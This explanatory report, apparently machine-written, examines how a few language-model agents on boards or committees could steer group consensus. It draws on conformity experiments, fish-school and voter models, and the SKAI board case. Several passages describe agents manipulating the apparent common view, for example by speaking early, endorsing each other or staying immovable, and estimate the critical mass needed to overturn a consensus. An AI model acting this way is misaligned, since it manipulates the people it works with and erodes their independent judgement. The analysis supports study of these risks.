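# How a few AI participants could steer consensus in human groups

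## What it means for a few participants to steer a group

Animal groups and human committees often have to settle on one course of action. A few members can influence the result more than their number suggests, and biologists, psychologists and mathematicians have studied how for decades. Researchers have recently begun to study groups in which some of the participants are artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Large language models, which are programs that learn from text to produce text, summarise meetings, advise the people in them and, in a few cases, vote.

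Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, added an AI system called SKAI to its board on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members of the board, which the country's prime minister chairs. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and analyses regulations and the board's own decisions since 2008, according to the fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025). The fund's chief executive says SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting, according to Birchall's *Bots in the boardroom* (2026), but the financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law. Unicase Law Firm's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) cites a statute that allows only a natural person to be a director. SKAI remains on the board as "an additional member on a pilot basis", according to *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft 2026 listing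 document for the national railway company.

It is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether SKAI has changed any of the board's decisions. If all eight members vote, SKAI's vote can change the outcome only when the other seven split four to three. Any further influence would have to come from changing what the other seven think before they vote.

Suppose a committee of six people and two language-model agents (models that send their own messages and make their own choices) must agree on one of two sites for a clinic, north or south. Both agents favour north from the start. After an hour of discussion, the committee chooses north. So far, there is no evidence that the agents steered it there.

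### Consensus and steering

*Simulation of Invertebrate Aggregation Shows the Importance of Stable Personality over Diversity*, a study of woodlice, defines a consensus decision as a collective decision with a single outcome to which the group adheres. When woodlice are offered two identical shelters, they gather under just one of them, at random. Suppose one woodlouse with a fixed liking for the left-hand shelter were added, and the whole group was there an hour later. That result alone wouldn't show that the added woodlouse had steered the others, because the group would have ended up there about half the time anyway.

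Steering, then, is a difference between what groups decide with certain participants present and what comparable groups decide without them. For the clinic committee:

steering towards north = (share of committees with the agents that choose north) − (share of comparable committees without them that choose north)

If 75 of 100 committees with the agents choose north, and 60 of 100 without them do, the agents steered by 15 percentage points. Assuming the agents never pushed a committee the other way, about 60 of the 75 would have chosen north anyway, and the minutes of a single meeting may not show whether the agents changed that committee's choice. An agent can also steer without intending to, since one that just talks a lot could produce the same difference as one instructed to win.

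The measured effect depends on which committees count as comparable. Committees that invite an AI may differ from those that don't, a problem that random assignment solves. The experimenter must also choose whether the agents join the six people or take the place of two others. If they join, the effect of an AI is mixed with the effect of a larger committee. Substituting them measures an AI against whoever would otherwise have had the seat. An average can also hide steering entirely if agents pull some committees north and others south. An experimenter can avoid this by assigning the agents' preferred site at random and counting how often committees choose it.

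*Best-of-n decision making by human groups* (Coucke, Dorigo and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind with people only. Groups of seven to ten, unable to talk to each other, moved avatars around a virtual space and had to gather on the largest of four circles. In some trials, two members saw an arrow above the right circle, and the others did not know whether anyone had this information, or who. With these two steering, groups succeeded in 98 per cent of trials, however hard the circles were to tell apart. In the matching trials without them, success fell as the circles became more alike.

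The same comparison can cover more than the option a group picks. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates how strongly a group converges from whose wording it converges on.

### Three routes of influence

The two agents might have moved the clinic committee in any of three ways. They might have supplied information nobody else had, such as that the southern site floods. They might have argued from facts everyone already had about bus routes and rents, showing that these favour the northern site more than the members had realised. Or they might have changed what seemed to be the common view. In that case, the agents speak early and endorse each other, and a member trying to gauge the group's opinion concludes that it leans north, without learning anything about either site.

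These routes mix in practice, but they call for different judgements. Members can check a claim about flooding and answer an argument. An impression of what the group thinks is harder to check, because it depends partly on other people's impressions.

Social psychologists have long disputed how far the effects of argument can be separated from the effects of seeing other people's positions. Their test case was group polarization, the tendency of a group's initial leaning to become more extreme after discussion. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends the view that arguments are enough to explain it, against critics who held that people also shift because they compare themselves with others. Putting opposed subgroups into the same discussion can help separate the two explanations. Comparison should move the subgroups further apart,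 whereas argument should bring them closer because each side hears reasons it had lacked. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two such experiments with 455 students, in which the subgroups moved much closer together. There was also some ordinary polarization, but it was small compared with the convergence.

Arguments help move a group, but repetition also matters. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it, and found that repeating a view made people's views more extreme. The effect was stronger in groups whose members picked up and repeated one another's arguments. A participant who gets others to restate what they already think may therefore make their views more extreme without offering any new reasons.

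The animal research is almost entirely about the apparent common view. *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups* (Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues, 2011) reports that, in models and fish schools, a stubborn minority gains influence over the group by "biasing the perceived consensus". Members tend to follow what looks like the majority around them, and those who won't change their preference make their own side look larger than it is.

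### Conformity

The apparent common view can sway people even when they can see that it is wrong. In the classic demonstration, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch asked groups of seven to nine male students to say aloud, in turn, which of three lines matched a fourth in length. He had told all but one of them to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. People who match such lines without pressure err less than 1 per cent of the time. The 123 uninstructed students went along with the false majority in 36.8 per cent of their choices, although about a quarter of them never did.

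In Asch's experiment, students erred 3.6 per cent of the time against a single planted opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three. The pressure hardly grew beyond that, even with fifteen opponents. But in each case a lone person faced a unanimous group. Two agents among six people are in a much weaker position, and Asch's results don't imply that they could sway the group by themselves. They might win over one person early, so that the next person to speak has heard three voices in a row agree. This is a conjecture about mixed groups (groups of people and language-model agents), which Asch's experiment cannot confirm.

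When one other participant gave the right answer, errors fell to a quarter of their former level. Errors also fell, to 9 per cent, when the other participant disagreed with the majority but gave an answer that was even more wrong. An AI member could therefore strengthen a consensus, but it could also weaken one by being the second member to disagree.

The students who yielded to the group all underestimated how often they had done so, and those who had an ally denied that the ally was the reason for their independence. Asking committee members whether the AI swayed them therefore can't replace comparing committees that had the AI with committees that didn't.

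Some of the participants who yielded told Asch they had decided the others must be right. Others wanted to hide what they took to be a defect in themselves. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) gave these motives the names still in use. Informational influence is accepting what another person says as evidence about reality. Normative influence is conforming to what others expect, whether or not one believes them.

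To separate the pressure to fit in from the belief that others may be right, Deutsch and Gerard reran the line test on 101 students, each set against three others who seemed to agree on the wrong line. Face to face, students followed the others into an average of 7.08 errors out of a possible 24. When they sat behind partitions, pressed buttons to answer and saw the others' supposed choices as lights, they made 5.92. Some of them had not understood that their answers were anonymous, so the true gap may be wider. In a third arrangement, also with partitions, the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors. The average rose to 12.47, even though the prize rewarded accuracy, and seven of the fifteen students mentioned, without prompting, that they had felt an obligation to the group. Committees also have shared goals, so their members may feel a similar obligation.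 When students wrote down their own answer before learning anyone else's, on an unsigned sheet that nobody collected, face-to-face errors dropped to an average of 1.67.

These are old experiments on American students. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions* reports that later repetitions found some decline in conformity in North America and some variation between cultures, but still a good deal of conformity wherever anyone ran the test. People may feel little or no need to fit in with a machine, so normative influence from an AI member may prove weak. But a person may still want to fit in with colleagues whose views the AI has already changed.

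### Member, facilitator, private adviser

*AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) describes AI systems entering groups in several roles, from assistive tool to participating member. Steering depends on who hears the system and whether its own position counts.

A member such as SKAI has a position that the group counts. A facilitator runs or summarises the discussion and has no vote. It may never state a preference, but it has unusual influence over what members think the group believes, because it can begin a summary with "most of you seem to favour north". Birchall notes that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. The two roles can overlap. Aiden Insight, which has an observer's seat on the board of an Abu Dhabi investment company, goes further than a facilitator usually does by proposing solutions during live discussions,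 according to Unicase Law Firm.

A private adviser talks to only one member. Birchall describes a director who has an AI argue against every proposed acquisition, and a chief executive who has one play the part of an activist investor. The rest of the board hears a colleague's opinion and cannot see what went into it. If several directors consult the same model the night before a meeting, their agreement in the morning will look like several independent judgements when it may be closer to one. Pippa Begg, who runs a company that makes AI software for boards, told Birchall that giving AI a formal vote would be "a dangerous leap". She may be right, but withholding the vote does not reduce the influence of the facilitator or the adviser.

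### Having no preference, and being right

In the animal research, "uninformed" is a technical word, and it misleads almost everyone at first. Couzin and colleagues apply it to individuals who lack a preference, or who lack information about the features on which the decision turns. In their model the second condition matters only because it produces the first: an uninformed member is one whose preference has a strength of about zero, so that it goes by what its neighbours do. Such a member need be neither ignorant nor foolish. An engineer who knows both clinic sites thoroughly and would be happy with either is uninformed in this sense. A member who has visited neither and insists on north is informed. (Coucke and colleagues use "informed" in its everyday meaning, for people who had seen the right answer.)

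In the fish experiment, such members helped return control from a stubborn minority to the majority. Couzin and colleagues say that this process works against any strongly held minority view, whatever its merits. It therefore does not necessarily improve the quality of decisions. Donald Saari, a mathematician who studies voting, said in Princeton University's *Less knowledge, more power* that the result describes when a consensus changes but leaves open whether the consensus is any good.

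Majority control and correctness are different standards, because a group can sometimes be right more often when a minority dictates to the rest. Suppose that seven people judge a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. Their majority will be right about 71 per cent of the time. But if an eighth person is right 80 per cent of the time, the group will be right more often if it lets that person decide than if it takes a majority vote. Katsikopoulos and King (2010), in *Swarm Intelligence in Animal Groups*, found a similar result across a range of simple models, where following an expert in one-off decisions was almost always more accurate than pooling everyone's view.

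Each standard is hard to apply in some cases. Correctness requires an answer that someone can check. Questions about lines and circles have one, but the best site for a clinic may depend on what the members value. Majority control requires a decision about whom to count. If four of the six people prefer south and the other two side with the two agents, the committee is split four to four, although most of the people want south. A departure from the first majority is also not always a loss, because people may change their minds for a good reason, such as learning that the southern site floods.

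### Do the animal findings carry over?

Couzin and colleagues thought their principle might extend to human groups because they found the same pattern in simpler models that represented neither fish nor physical space. The individuals in these models tend to adopt the opinion that seems most common around them, and they differ in how strongly they resist changing their minds. The principle could therefore apply to any group with those two features, whatever kind of members it has.

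People usually decide by talking and animals by moving, so researchers have studied the two in very different settings. Coucke and colleagues warn that this makes it uncertain how well findings transfer between them. A fish can act on a strong preference only by swimming, while a language-model agent can also report facts and build arguments, neither of which the animal models include, and people can ask it to explain itself.

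The central question is whether findings about a stubborn minority in a school of fish also apply to AI members of a human group. The answer depends largely on how readily people in a mixed group side with an apparent majority, and on how much harder it is to change a language-model agent's position than a person's. Experiments can measure both.

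## Leaders and undecided members in moving animal groups

Two papers led by the biologist Iain Couzin are the main basis for the idea that a stubborn minority can lead an animal group, and that undecided members can take the lead away from that minority. The first, from 2005, is about how a few animals that know the way can guide others that don't. The second, from 2011, is about what happens when a determined minority opposes a less determined majority, first in simulations and then in a tank of fish.

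### How a few members guide a group

Fish in a large school can see only their nearest neighbours, and most have no signal for "follow me". In 2005, Couzin, Krause and colleagues asked whether a few knowledgeable members could still guide such a group (*Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*). They simulated animals that each update their desired direction of travel every fifth of a second, based on the positions and current directions of the animals nearby.

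Avoiding collisions comes first. If any neighbours are closer than a set minimum distance, animal i turns away from them:

dᵢ = − Σ (cⱼ − cᵢ) / |cⱼ − cᵢ|

If nobody is too close, the animal moves towards the neighbours within a wider range and lines up with their direction of travel:

dᵢ = Σ (cⱼ − cᵢ) / |cⱼ − cᵢ| + Σ vⱼ / |vⱼ|

Each fraction is an arrow of length one, so every neighbour within range counts equally. For most of the group, that is the whole model. Informed members also have a preferred direction g, perhaps towards food, which they add to the social direction with a weight omega (ω):

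dᵢ′ = (d̂ᵢ + ω gᵢ) / |d̂ᵢ + ω gᵢ|

Here d̂ is the social direction, scaled to length one. The preference has no effect when omega is 0, weighs as much as all the neighbours together when omega is 1, and outweighs them when omega is above 1. Suppose an animal's neighbours draw it east and its own preference is north. It heads 17 degrees north of east if omega is 0.3, north-east if omega is 1, and 63 degrees north of east if omega is 2. The simulation then adds a small random error and limits how sharply the animal can turn.

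No animal in this model knows which others are informed, or whether any are. An informed member leads only because it turns towards its goal a little more than its neighbours would, and they adjust to it. Couzin and colleagues measured how closely the group's final course matched the preferred direction, over 400 runs for each setting. Accuracy rose with the share of informed members and then levelled off, and larger groups needed a smaller share to reach a given accuracy. A larger group does not necessarily need fewer leaders, since five leaders make up 10 per cent of a group of 50 but only 2.5 per cent of a group of 200. In real honeybee swarms, about 5 per cent of the bees can guide the swarm to a new nest, according to earlier research that the paper cites.

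The strength of the leaders' preference mattered most when there were neither very few leaders nor very many. In groups of 50, strengthening the preference made little difference with one informed member or with 25, but with five it made the group much more accurate. It also made the group more likely to break up, because leaders who pay too little attention to their neighbours can leave them behind. People who know the way show some of the same independence. In Coucke and colleagues' circle task, the members who had seen the arrow were less drawn towards the centre of the group than the others.

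The leaders may also disagree. Couzin and colleagues put two informed subsets of five into a group of 100 and gave each subset a different preferred direction, held equally strongly. When the two directions were close together, the group travelled along their average. When they were far apart, it chose one of them at random. Adding one member to one subset, making it six against five, was enough to make the group choose the majority's direction when the two were far apart.

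The switch from averaging to choosing came at smaller angles when omega could change during the journey. An informed member's omega rose whenever it was travelling within a 20-degree arc of its preferred direction and otherwise slowly fell, so members on the losing side gradually gave up. When each side had ten members but one side's directions were subject to error, the group tended to follow the more accurate side, presumably because members who err in different directions partly cancel each other out.

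In these contests, about 80 to 90 percent of members had no preference, and the two sides held their preferences equally strongly. The 2011 paper varied both the share of undecided members and the relative strength of the two sides' preferences.

### A minority that cares more

In the 2011 simulations, Couzin and colleagues replaced the two directions with two targets, so that a group could not compromise by travelling between them. Six members preferred one target with an omega of 0.3, and five preferred the other. When both preferences were equally strong, the group usually chose the majority's target. As the minority's omega rose above 0.3, the group chose the minority's target more and more often, until the minority controlled the outcome.

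They then added uninformed members, whose omega was about zero. When the minority's omega was 0.40 or 0.42, values at which the minority had been winning, the uninformed members tended to return control to the majority. This effect grew as more of them were added, up to a point, and then slowly faded. Each result comes from 20,000 runs, and the percentages exclude the infrequent runs in which the group split.

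A small calculation, much simpler than the model itself, shows how this can happen. If each side's pull is its number of members times their omega, the majority's pull is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 and the minority's is 5 × 0.42 = 2.1, so the minority leads. Suppose an uninformed member then looks at three of the eleven informed members at random and joins the side that most of them belong to. There are 165 possible trios. All three belong to the majority in 20 of them, and two of the three do in 75, so the newcomer joins the majority in 95 of the 165 cases, or 58 per cent. It can see where the others are heading but not how strongly they prefer that direction, so the minority's stronger preference has no effect on it.

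The majority makes up only 55 per cent of the informed members, and the newcomer sides with it slightly more often than that. The lead then grows as more uninformed members join. If ten join and split six to four, the majority's side has twelve members against nine, and another newcomer looking at three of those 21 would join it 61 per cent of the time. The minority may eventually give way too. In the 2005 formula, a member with an omega of 0.42 gives its neighbours more than twice as much weight as its own preference, so it will follow them if enough of them go the other way.

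The same arithmetic may explain why the effect fades. If a group has ten uninformed members and one of them looks at three of the other 20 animals, it will see only other uninformed members about 7 per cent of the time. With a hundred uninformed members, this happens 73 per cent of the time. Most of them are then copying other uninformed members, and chance movements outweigh the difference between six and five. In the simulations, very large numbers of uninformed members helped neither side much. According to the University of Bristol's press release about the study, a group with too many of them stops functioning coherently.

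### The sudden switch

To see whether the result depended on the details of movement, Couzin and colleagues also built two models without physical space. One treats the decision as the spread of a social convention. The other treats members as points in a network whose links keep changing, where each member responds only to those it is linked to.

In the network model, adding uninformed members can abruptly shift control from the minority to the majority. When there are few uninformed members, the model has one stable state, in which the minority's option prevails, and the group reaches it from any starting point. Adding more uninformed members at first leaves this outcome unchanged. At a certain density, a second stable state appears, in which the majority's option prevails, together with an unstable state that forms the boundary between the two. Groups that start on the majority's side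 of this boundary now settle on the majority's option. Mathematicians call this simultaneous appearance of a stable and an unstable state a saddle-node bifurcation. Near this point, a few more uninformed members can reverse the group's decision.

The old stable state remains when the new one appears, so a group that had already settled on the minority's option might stay there even if uninformed members arrived later. If committees behave similarly, undecided members would need to be present from the start to have much effect, but this is an inference from the mathematics.

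Uninformed members also can't always stop a majority from losing to a minority that cares more. Couzin and colleagues mapped the outcomes of the network model according to how much larger the majority was and how much more the minority cared. In one region of the map the majority wins with or without uninformed members, and in another the minority wins however many of them there are. Adding them changes the result only in the region between. Couzin's claim in the Bristol press release that "the strength of an opinion no longer matters" when the uninformed take part is therefore true of part of the map at most.

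### The golden shiner experiment

Golden shiners are freshwater fish that school tightly. Christos Ioannou, who ran the experiment, trained some of them to swim to a blue target and others to swim to a yellow one. The fish learned to go to yellow much more quickly and reliably than to blue. Ioannou and Couzin weren't sure at first whether to throw the data out, according to *Behind the scenes* (2015), a blog post based on interviews with the researchers. Couzin then realised that the bias was useful, because fish trained to yellow could represent members with a strong preference and fish trained to blue could represent members with a weaker one.

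In the main experiment, six blue-trained fish and five yellow-trained fish swam together with 0, 5 or 10 untrained fish. Ioannou ran 18 trials with each number of untrained fish. Without untrained fish, the yellow-trained minority usually prevailed, winning over 80 per cent of trials according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Could the Information Age Make Democracy Less Functional*, though that figure does not appear in the text of the original paper. As the number of untrained fish rose, the schools went to the majority's blue target more often. A likelihood-ratio test of this trend gave 5.60, with a p-value of 0.018. If untrained fish made no difference, a trend at least this strong would occur by chance in about one in 55 such experiments.

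A control experiment reversed the colours, so that the six fish in the majority also had the stronger preference. The majority won 72 per cent of these trials: 12 of 18 with no untrained fish, 16 of 18 with five and 11 of 18 with ten. The untrained fish had no detectable effect (test statistic 0.14, p-value 0.71). This helps to rule out that untrained fish simply draw a school towards blue, since yellow, the majority's colour here, should then have won less often as untrained fish were added.

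The experiment is less good at ruling out noise. If the untrained fish had only made the school's choice more random, the blue target's share of wins would still have risen from under 20 per cent towards 50, without any fish responding to the majority. The same noise should have pulled the majority's share in the control down towards 50 per cent. That share went from 67 per cent to 89 and then 61, which shows no clear decline, but 18 trials are too few to exclude one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 12 wins in 18 trials is about 44 to 84 per cent.

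In groups without untrained fish, yellow-trained fish apparently won more often as a minority of five against six than as a majority of six against five. The theory does not predict this, and with such small samples, chance is enough to explain it.

Adding untrained fish also made the schools larger, from 11 fish to 16 and then 21, so the trials cannot fully separate the effect of having no preference from the effect of group size. Comparison schools of the same sizes, made up only of trained fish in the same six-to-five proportion, would have helped. The untrained fish were also not perfectly neutral, because shiners have a spontaneous bias towards yellow. This makes the finding more impressive, since adding them shifted the schools towards blue despite that bias.

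The yellow bias is harder to interpret as evidence about conviction. The strong preference was always for yellow, so anything else special about yellow targets, such as being easier to see, would have looked like the effect of conviction. The researchers also relied on whatever strength of preference the fish already had, whereas in the simulations they could set it themselves.

The 2011 paper presents the trials as a test of a prediction, but Ioannou recalls in *Behind the scenes* that there was "quite a delay" between running the experiments and realising that the model predicted the effect only when one preference was stronger. The trials therefore show that the model matches the fish's behaviour, but the researchers had not fully worked out the prediction before running them.

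Both the model and the experiment had only two options. With three, the largest faction may be smaller than the other two combined. Undecided members who followed the largest faction would then strengthen an option that most informed members oppose, so calling the result majority control would be misleading.

### Later work on animals

Nobody seems to have repeated the shiner experiment. The closest later experiment used cockroaches choosing between a scented shelter and an unscented one. Calvo Martín, Eeckhout and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus driven by a minority in heterogenous groups of the cockroach*, mixed cockroaches that preferred the scented shelter with others conditioned to have no preference. (They call the first kind "naive", although these are the informed members in this report's sense.) Groups with more cockroaches that had a preference chose the scented shelter more often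 and faster, but the proportion did not affect how robust the consensus was. This fits the finding that members with a preference lead members without one. However, no cockroaches preferred the unscented shelter, so there was no opposing majority for the indifferent ones to support.

Researchers have also fitted GPS collars to almost all the adults in a troop of wild baboons. The baboons' movements matched the predictions of both the 2005 and the 2011 papers, according to *Collective Decision-Making*, a Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior page about the research of Couzin's own group. Tracking data are well suited to testing the 2005 prediction, which is that animals should average two directions that are close together and choose the majority's direction when the two are far apart. Tracking is weaker evidence for the 2011 prediction, because measuring what undecided baboons contribute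 would require comparing similar troops with more and fewer of them.

### When undecided members help the minority

In the worked example above, the uninformed member looked at three others and joined the larger side. Under a different rule, uninformed members can have the opposite effect. Andrew Hartnett, who had worked on the 2011 models as a graduate student, published a model with colleagues in 2016 in which the steepness of members' response to those around them can vary. Sarkanych, Sevinchan and colleagues (2024), in *Consensus decision making on a complete graph*, set out the model and extend it. A member with n₊ neighbours in favour of one option and n₋ in favour of the other feels a social pull of

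h = (w n₊ − n₋) / (w n₊ + n₋)

where w is the member's own bias. It is 1 for an undecided member, more than 1 for a member who leans towards the first option and less than 1 for a member who leans towards the second. The member then chooses the first option with probability

G = ½ [1 + tanh(bh) / tanh(b)]

The function tanh is S-shaped, and b sets how steep the S is. Take an undecided member who sees six neighbours on one side and five on the other. When b is close to 0, the member sides with the six 55 per cent of the time, which matches their share of the neighbours. When b is 5, it does so 71 per cent of the time, and when b is infinite, it always does. For this split, the rule of looking at three others is equivalent to a b of about 1.5, which is fairly mild majority-following.

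Undecided members in Hartnett's model strengthen the majority, even against a strongly biased minority, when they respond nearly in proportion to each side's support. If their response is very steep, they strengthen the biased minority instead. A plausible reason is that steep responders all join whichever side is ahead early on. That is often the side whose members don't waver, and the group then settles on its choice before the majority's larger numbers can affect the outcome.

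It isn't clear which kind of response real animals have. Ward, Krause and Sumpter (2012), in *Quorum Decision-Making in Foraging Fish Shoals*, found that sticklebacks follow others to and from a patch of food by a quorum rule, meaning that the chance of following rises steeply once the number of fish already moving passes a threshold. This looks more like the steep version of the model, in which undecided members help the minority. But sticklebacks are a different species from shiners, and a threshold number of fish isn't quite the same as a steep response to a proportion.

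Undecided people on a committee with AI members could help either side, depending on how strongly they respond to the apparent favourite. Leaning only slightly towards it may protect the majority, but swinging sharply towards it may let the participants who were most insistent at the start decide the outcome. A language-model agent could easily be one of those participants.

An extension by Sarkanych and colleagues raises a further doubt. They let every member respond to the whole group, added random fluctuations and calculated where opinion would settle. In one case, 70 per cent of the group were undecided and the rest were split 60 to 40, with the majority's bias set at w = 1.5. The minority, which leaned the other way, won when its w was below about 0.54 and lost when it was above about 0.55.

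At this point, their formula gives the two sides about the same total pull when opinion in the group is evenly split. Each majority member feels a pull of 0.2 towards its own side, for a total of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and each minority member feels a pull of about 0.3, for a total of about 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The outcome therefore depends on each side's size multiplied by the strength of its members' pull, much like the comparison of 1.8 and 2.1 above, even though most of the group is undecided. The undecided members here amplify the side with the larger total, which may be the one with fewer members.

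### What undecided members might be doing

In Couzin's models, uninformed members restore majority control because they respond quickly to numbers. *Decision making in heterogeneous self-propelled particle systems* (Estrada-Rodriguez, Villegas-Morral and Wolfram, 2025) reports a related effect from undecided members who do not respond at all. In its model, opinions range from −1 to +1. Six followers weakly prefer −1, and five leaders prefer +1 ten times as strongly. Without undecided members, the average opinion settles at about 0.8, close to the leaders' preference. If ten undecided members join and everyone influences everyone else, the newcomers also drift towards the leaders' view. The average falls, to about 0.3, only when the undecided members stay fixed at zero and influence the followers but not the leaders.

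An average of 0.3 is still on the leaders' side, so the undecided members have diluted the minority's influence without returning control to the majority. This version of the model is also a poor test of majority control because it averages each subgroup's influence over that subgroup's members. As a result, when everybody interacts, the numbers of leaders and followers cancel out of the final result.

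Estrada-Rodriguez and colleagues also simulated the movement of a group with 20 leaders, 50 followers and 20 undecided members whose opinions again stayed fixed. The group went to the majority's target in about 43 per cent of 200 runs and to the minority's in about 20 per cent. It swam in circles in about 20 per cent and headed somewhere else in the rest. When the leaders' conviction was five times as strong, the group never went to the majority's target, however many undecided members there were.

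Undecided members might also slow the breakdown of a compromise. Colombo, Eyrea Irazú and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making*, model a group of two close-knit clusters joined by a thin link, each with leaders who prefer a different direction. As the leaders' directions move apart, the group holds a compromise until it reaches a breaking point. The undecided members add a kind of friction that doesn't move the breaking point but slows the change that follows, so the compromise seems to last longer than it does. If the disagreement grows at a steady rate, doubling the friction increases the gap between the real breaking point and the visible one by about 59 per cent.

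This benefit differs from majority control because the model is about whether a compromise survives, not which side wins. Colombo and colleagues say the existing fish data cannot test their law of delay. They compared their model with ten runs of a swarm of 100 small robots and found a similarly drawn-out decision, which they regard as "supportive rather than decisive" because other mechanisms could produce it too.

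Undecided members may also help a group reach any decision at all. *In the Dark* (Werntz and Oppenheimer, 2022) adapted the shiner study to polarized human groups, but only in simulation. The two factions had six members each and cared equally, so undecided members could not restore control to a majority. Adding six undecided members modestly raised the chance of consensus, from 72.2 to 78.7 per cent. With 20 members in each faction and 20 undecided members, the gain was only about 3 percentage points. One or two undecided members slowed the small groups down, and it took at least three to speed them up.

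All of these models take it as given that members copy one another. Mann (2020), in *Collective decision-making by rational agents with differing preferences*, starts from the reason for copying, which is that other members' choices carry information. Those choices are less informative when members want different things. If a colleague chooses the northern clinic site because it is near her home, her choice reveals little about which site is better for anyone else. A member who understood that would have less reason to follow her, or to follow a majority made up of people like her. People can often make such distinctions, though fish in a tank may be unable to.

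### Conviction and knowledge

*Can Ignorance Promote Democracy?* (West and Bergstrom, 2011), a commentary published with the fish study, describes uninformed members as a check on a "manipulative minority". However, the model does not include manipulation. The minority differs from the majority only in number, target and omega, so uninformed members check a minority view equally whether it is well founded or baseless.

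Whether this is good depends on where the strong preference comes from. Suppose omega reflects knowledge. Six members who are each right 60 per cent of the time choose blue, while five who are each right 65 per cent of the time choose yellow. If they judge independently, and neither target was more likely to be right beforehand, yellow has about a 66 per cent chance of being right. Uninformed members who returned control to the majority would cut the group's chance of being right to 34 per cent.

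The shiners' preference for yellow was not knowledge of this kind, and the other fish could learn nothing useful from their persistence. The same may be true of a language-model agent instructed to argue for the northern site. It can be just as persistent whether or not that site is better, so the people on the committee may be unable to judge the site by the agent's persistence.

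## Mathematical models of stubborn minorities in opinions and conventions

The real and simulated fish had to stay together while they chose, so their influence on one another depended on where they swam. Two families of mathematical models leave out movement and keep only social influence. One describes people who copy one another's opinions, and the other describes how a population settles on a convention, such as a name for something. Both can include committed members, which many of the papers call zealots, who never change position. A language-model agent instructed to support one option would be a committed member if nothing anyone said could change its position.

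### Copying one other member

In the voter model, everyone holds one of two options, A or B. Members take turns in random order, and each adopts the option of another member picked at random. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) added committed members on both sides. The rest are undecided, meaning they hold whichever option they last copied.

Suppose m members are committed to A, n are committed to B and u are undecided, and a share x of the undecided currently hold A. An undecided member switches to A by copying anyone who holds A, and to B by copying anyone who holds B. The two kinds of switch happen at rates proportional to

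B to A: u(1 − x) × (m + ux)

A to B: ux × (n + u(1 − x))

When undecided members copy one another, they add the same amount, u²x(1 − x), to both rates, so this part cancels out. The rates balance when (1 − x)m = xn, which gives the long-run average:

x = m / (m + n)

If two AI members of the clinic committee are committed to the northern site and six people are committed to the southern one, average support for the northern site among undecided members will be 2 / (2 + 6), or 25 per cent, however many undecided members there are. Each undecided member's opinion came from someone else, who may have got it from another person, and so on back to a committed member. Each of the eight committed members is equally likely to be the original source.

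North's chance of winning differs from its average support because opinion keeps fluctuating. If the committee takes a majority vote at a random moment, the model implies that north can't win with four or fewer undecided members. It wins about 1 per cent of the time with ten, and about 6 per cent with a very large number. Having more undecided members also slows the approach to average support. If a round is the time it takes for each member to have one turn on average, most of the approach takes two or three rounds with ten undecided members and about 14 with a hundred, so a real meeting might end first.

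The 25 per cent also depends on all six people being immovable. If only one is immovable and the other five start out in favour of south but can change their minds, support for north rises to 2 / (2 + 1), or 67 per cent. The formula includes only people who will never change their minds, and there may be far fewer of them than people who hold an opinion.

If nobody is committed to B, the formula gives 100 per cent for A, even when only one member is committed to A. *Breaking co-existence* (Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) confirms that one committed member ensures consensus on its option in any finite group. Without commitment, an option's chance of winning equals its initial share, so one ordinary supporter of A in a group of eight would prevail one time in eight. If that supporter never switches, A is certain to win, and the model's rates imply that this takes about 11 rounds on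 average.

This assumes that everyone is equally likely to be copied. If undecided members copied each agent three times as often as each of the others, perhaps because the agents talked more, two agents would have as much influence as six people, and average support for north would be 50 per cent.

### Responding to numbers

Someone who copies one random member adopts each option in proportion to its support. Someone who follows the majority adopts the more common option with a probability higher than its share among those observed. Mobilia (2015), in *Nonlinear q-voter model with inflexible zealots*, studied a version of majority-following in which an undecided member consults q others and switches only if they all agree. If 60 per cent of the group hold A and q is 2, both hold A 36 per cent of the time and both hold B 16 per cent of the time. The member is then more than twice as likely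 to be swayed to A as to B, compared with one and a half times as likely under plain copying.

In this model, an option's pull is its share of the group raised to the power q. q doesn't have to be a whole number, and Kitching and colleagues also consider values below 1, which give a small faction disproportionately large influence. The table applies Mobilia's formula to the two agents and six people, all immovable, and gives the average percentage of undecided members who hold the agents' option.

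| Undecided members | Weaker than proportional (exponent 0.5) | Plain copying (exponent 1) | Majority-following (exponent 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 25 | 9 |
| 4 | 39 | 25 | 6 |
| 10 | 41 | 25 | 2 |

Whether adding undecided members protects a group from the agents depends on how those members respond to the number of people holding each view. If they simply copy others, adding more of them makes no difference to the average. If they follow the majority, adding more works against the agents, as it did against the stubborn minority in the fish experiment. If they respond less than proportionally, adding more helps the agents.

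It isn't clear which column of the table best describes people. Kitching and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Bibb Latané in which a group's influence grew with its size to the power of 0.24 or 0.46, and studies of language change that suggest an exponent of 1.31. The first two exponents belong on the left of the table and the third between the middle and the right. No single exponent fits the students in Asch's experiments, because the pressure on them rose steeply up to three opponents and then levelled off.

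In Hartnett's model, a very steep response helped the minority, which seemed to be the opposite result, but that minority held its view more strongly than the majority did. In the table neither side ever yields, so the agents have no advantage in conviction to offset the six people's advantage in numbers.

### When only one side is immovable

The opposite case may be more realistic, where the AI members never yield and all the people can be persuaded. Under plain copying, everyone eventually adopts the AI members' position. Under majority-following in a very large population, the AI members can overturn an established consensus only if their share of the group reaches a critical mass. Mobilia calculates this share as about 17 per cent when two others must agree to change a person's mind, 25 per cent when three must and 33 per cent when five must.

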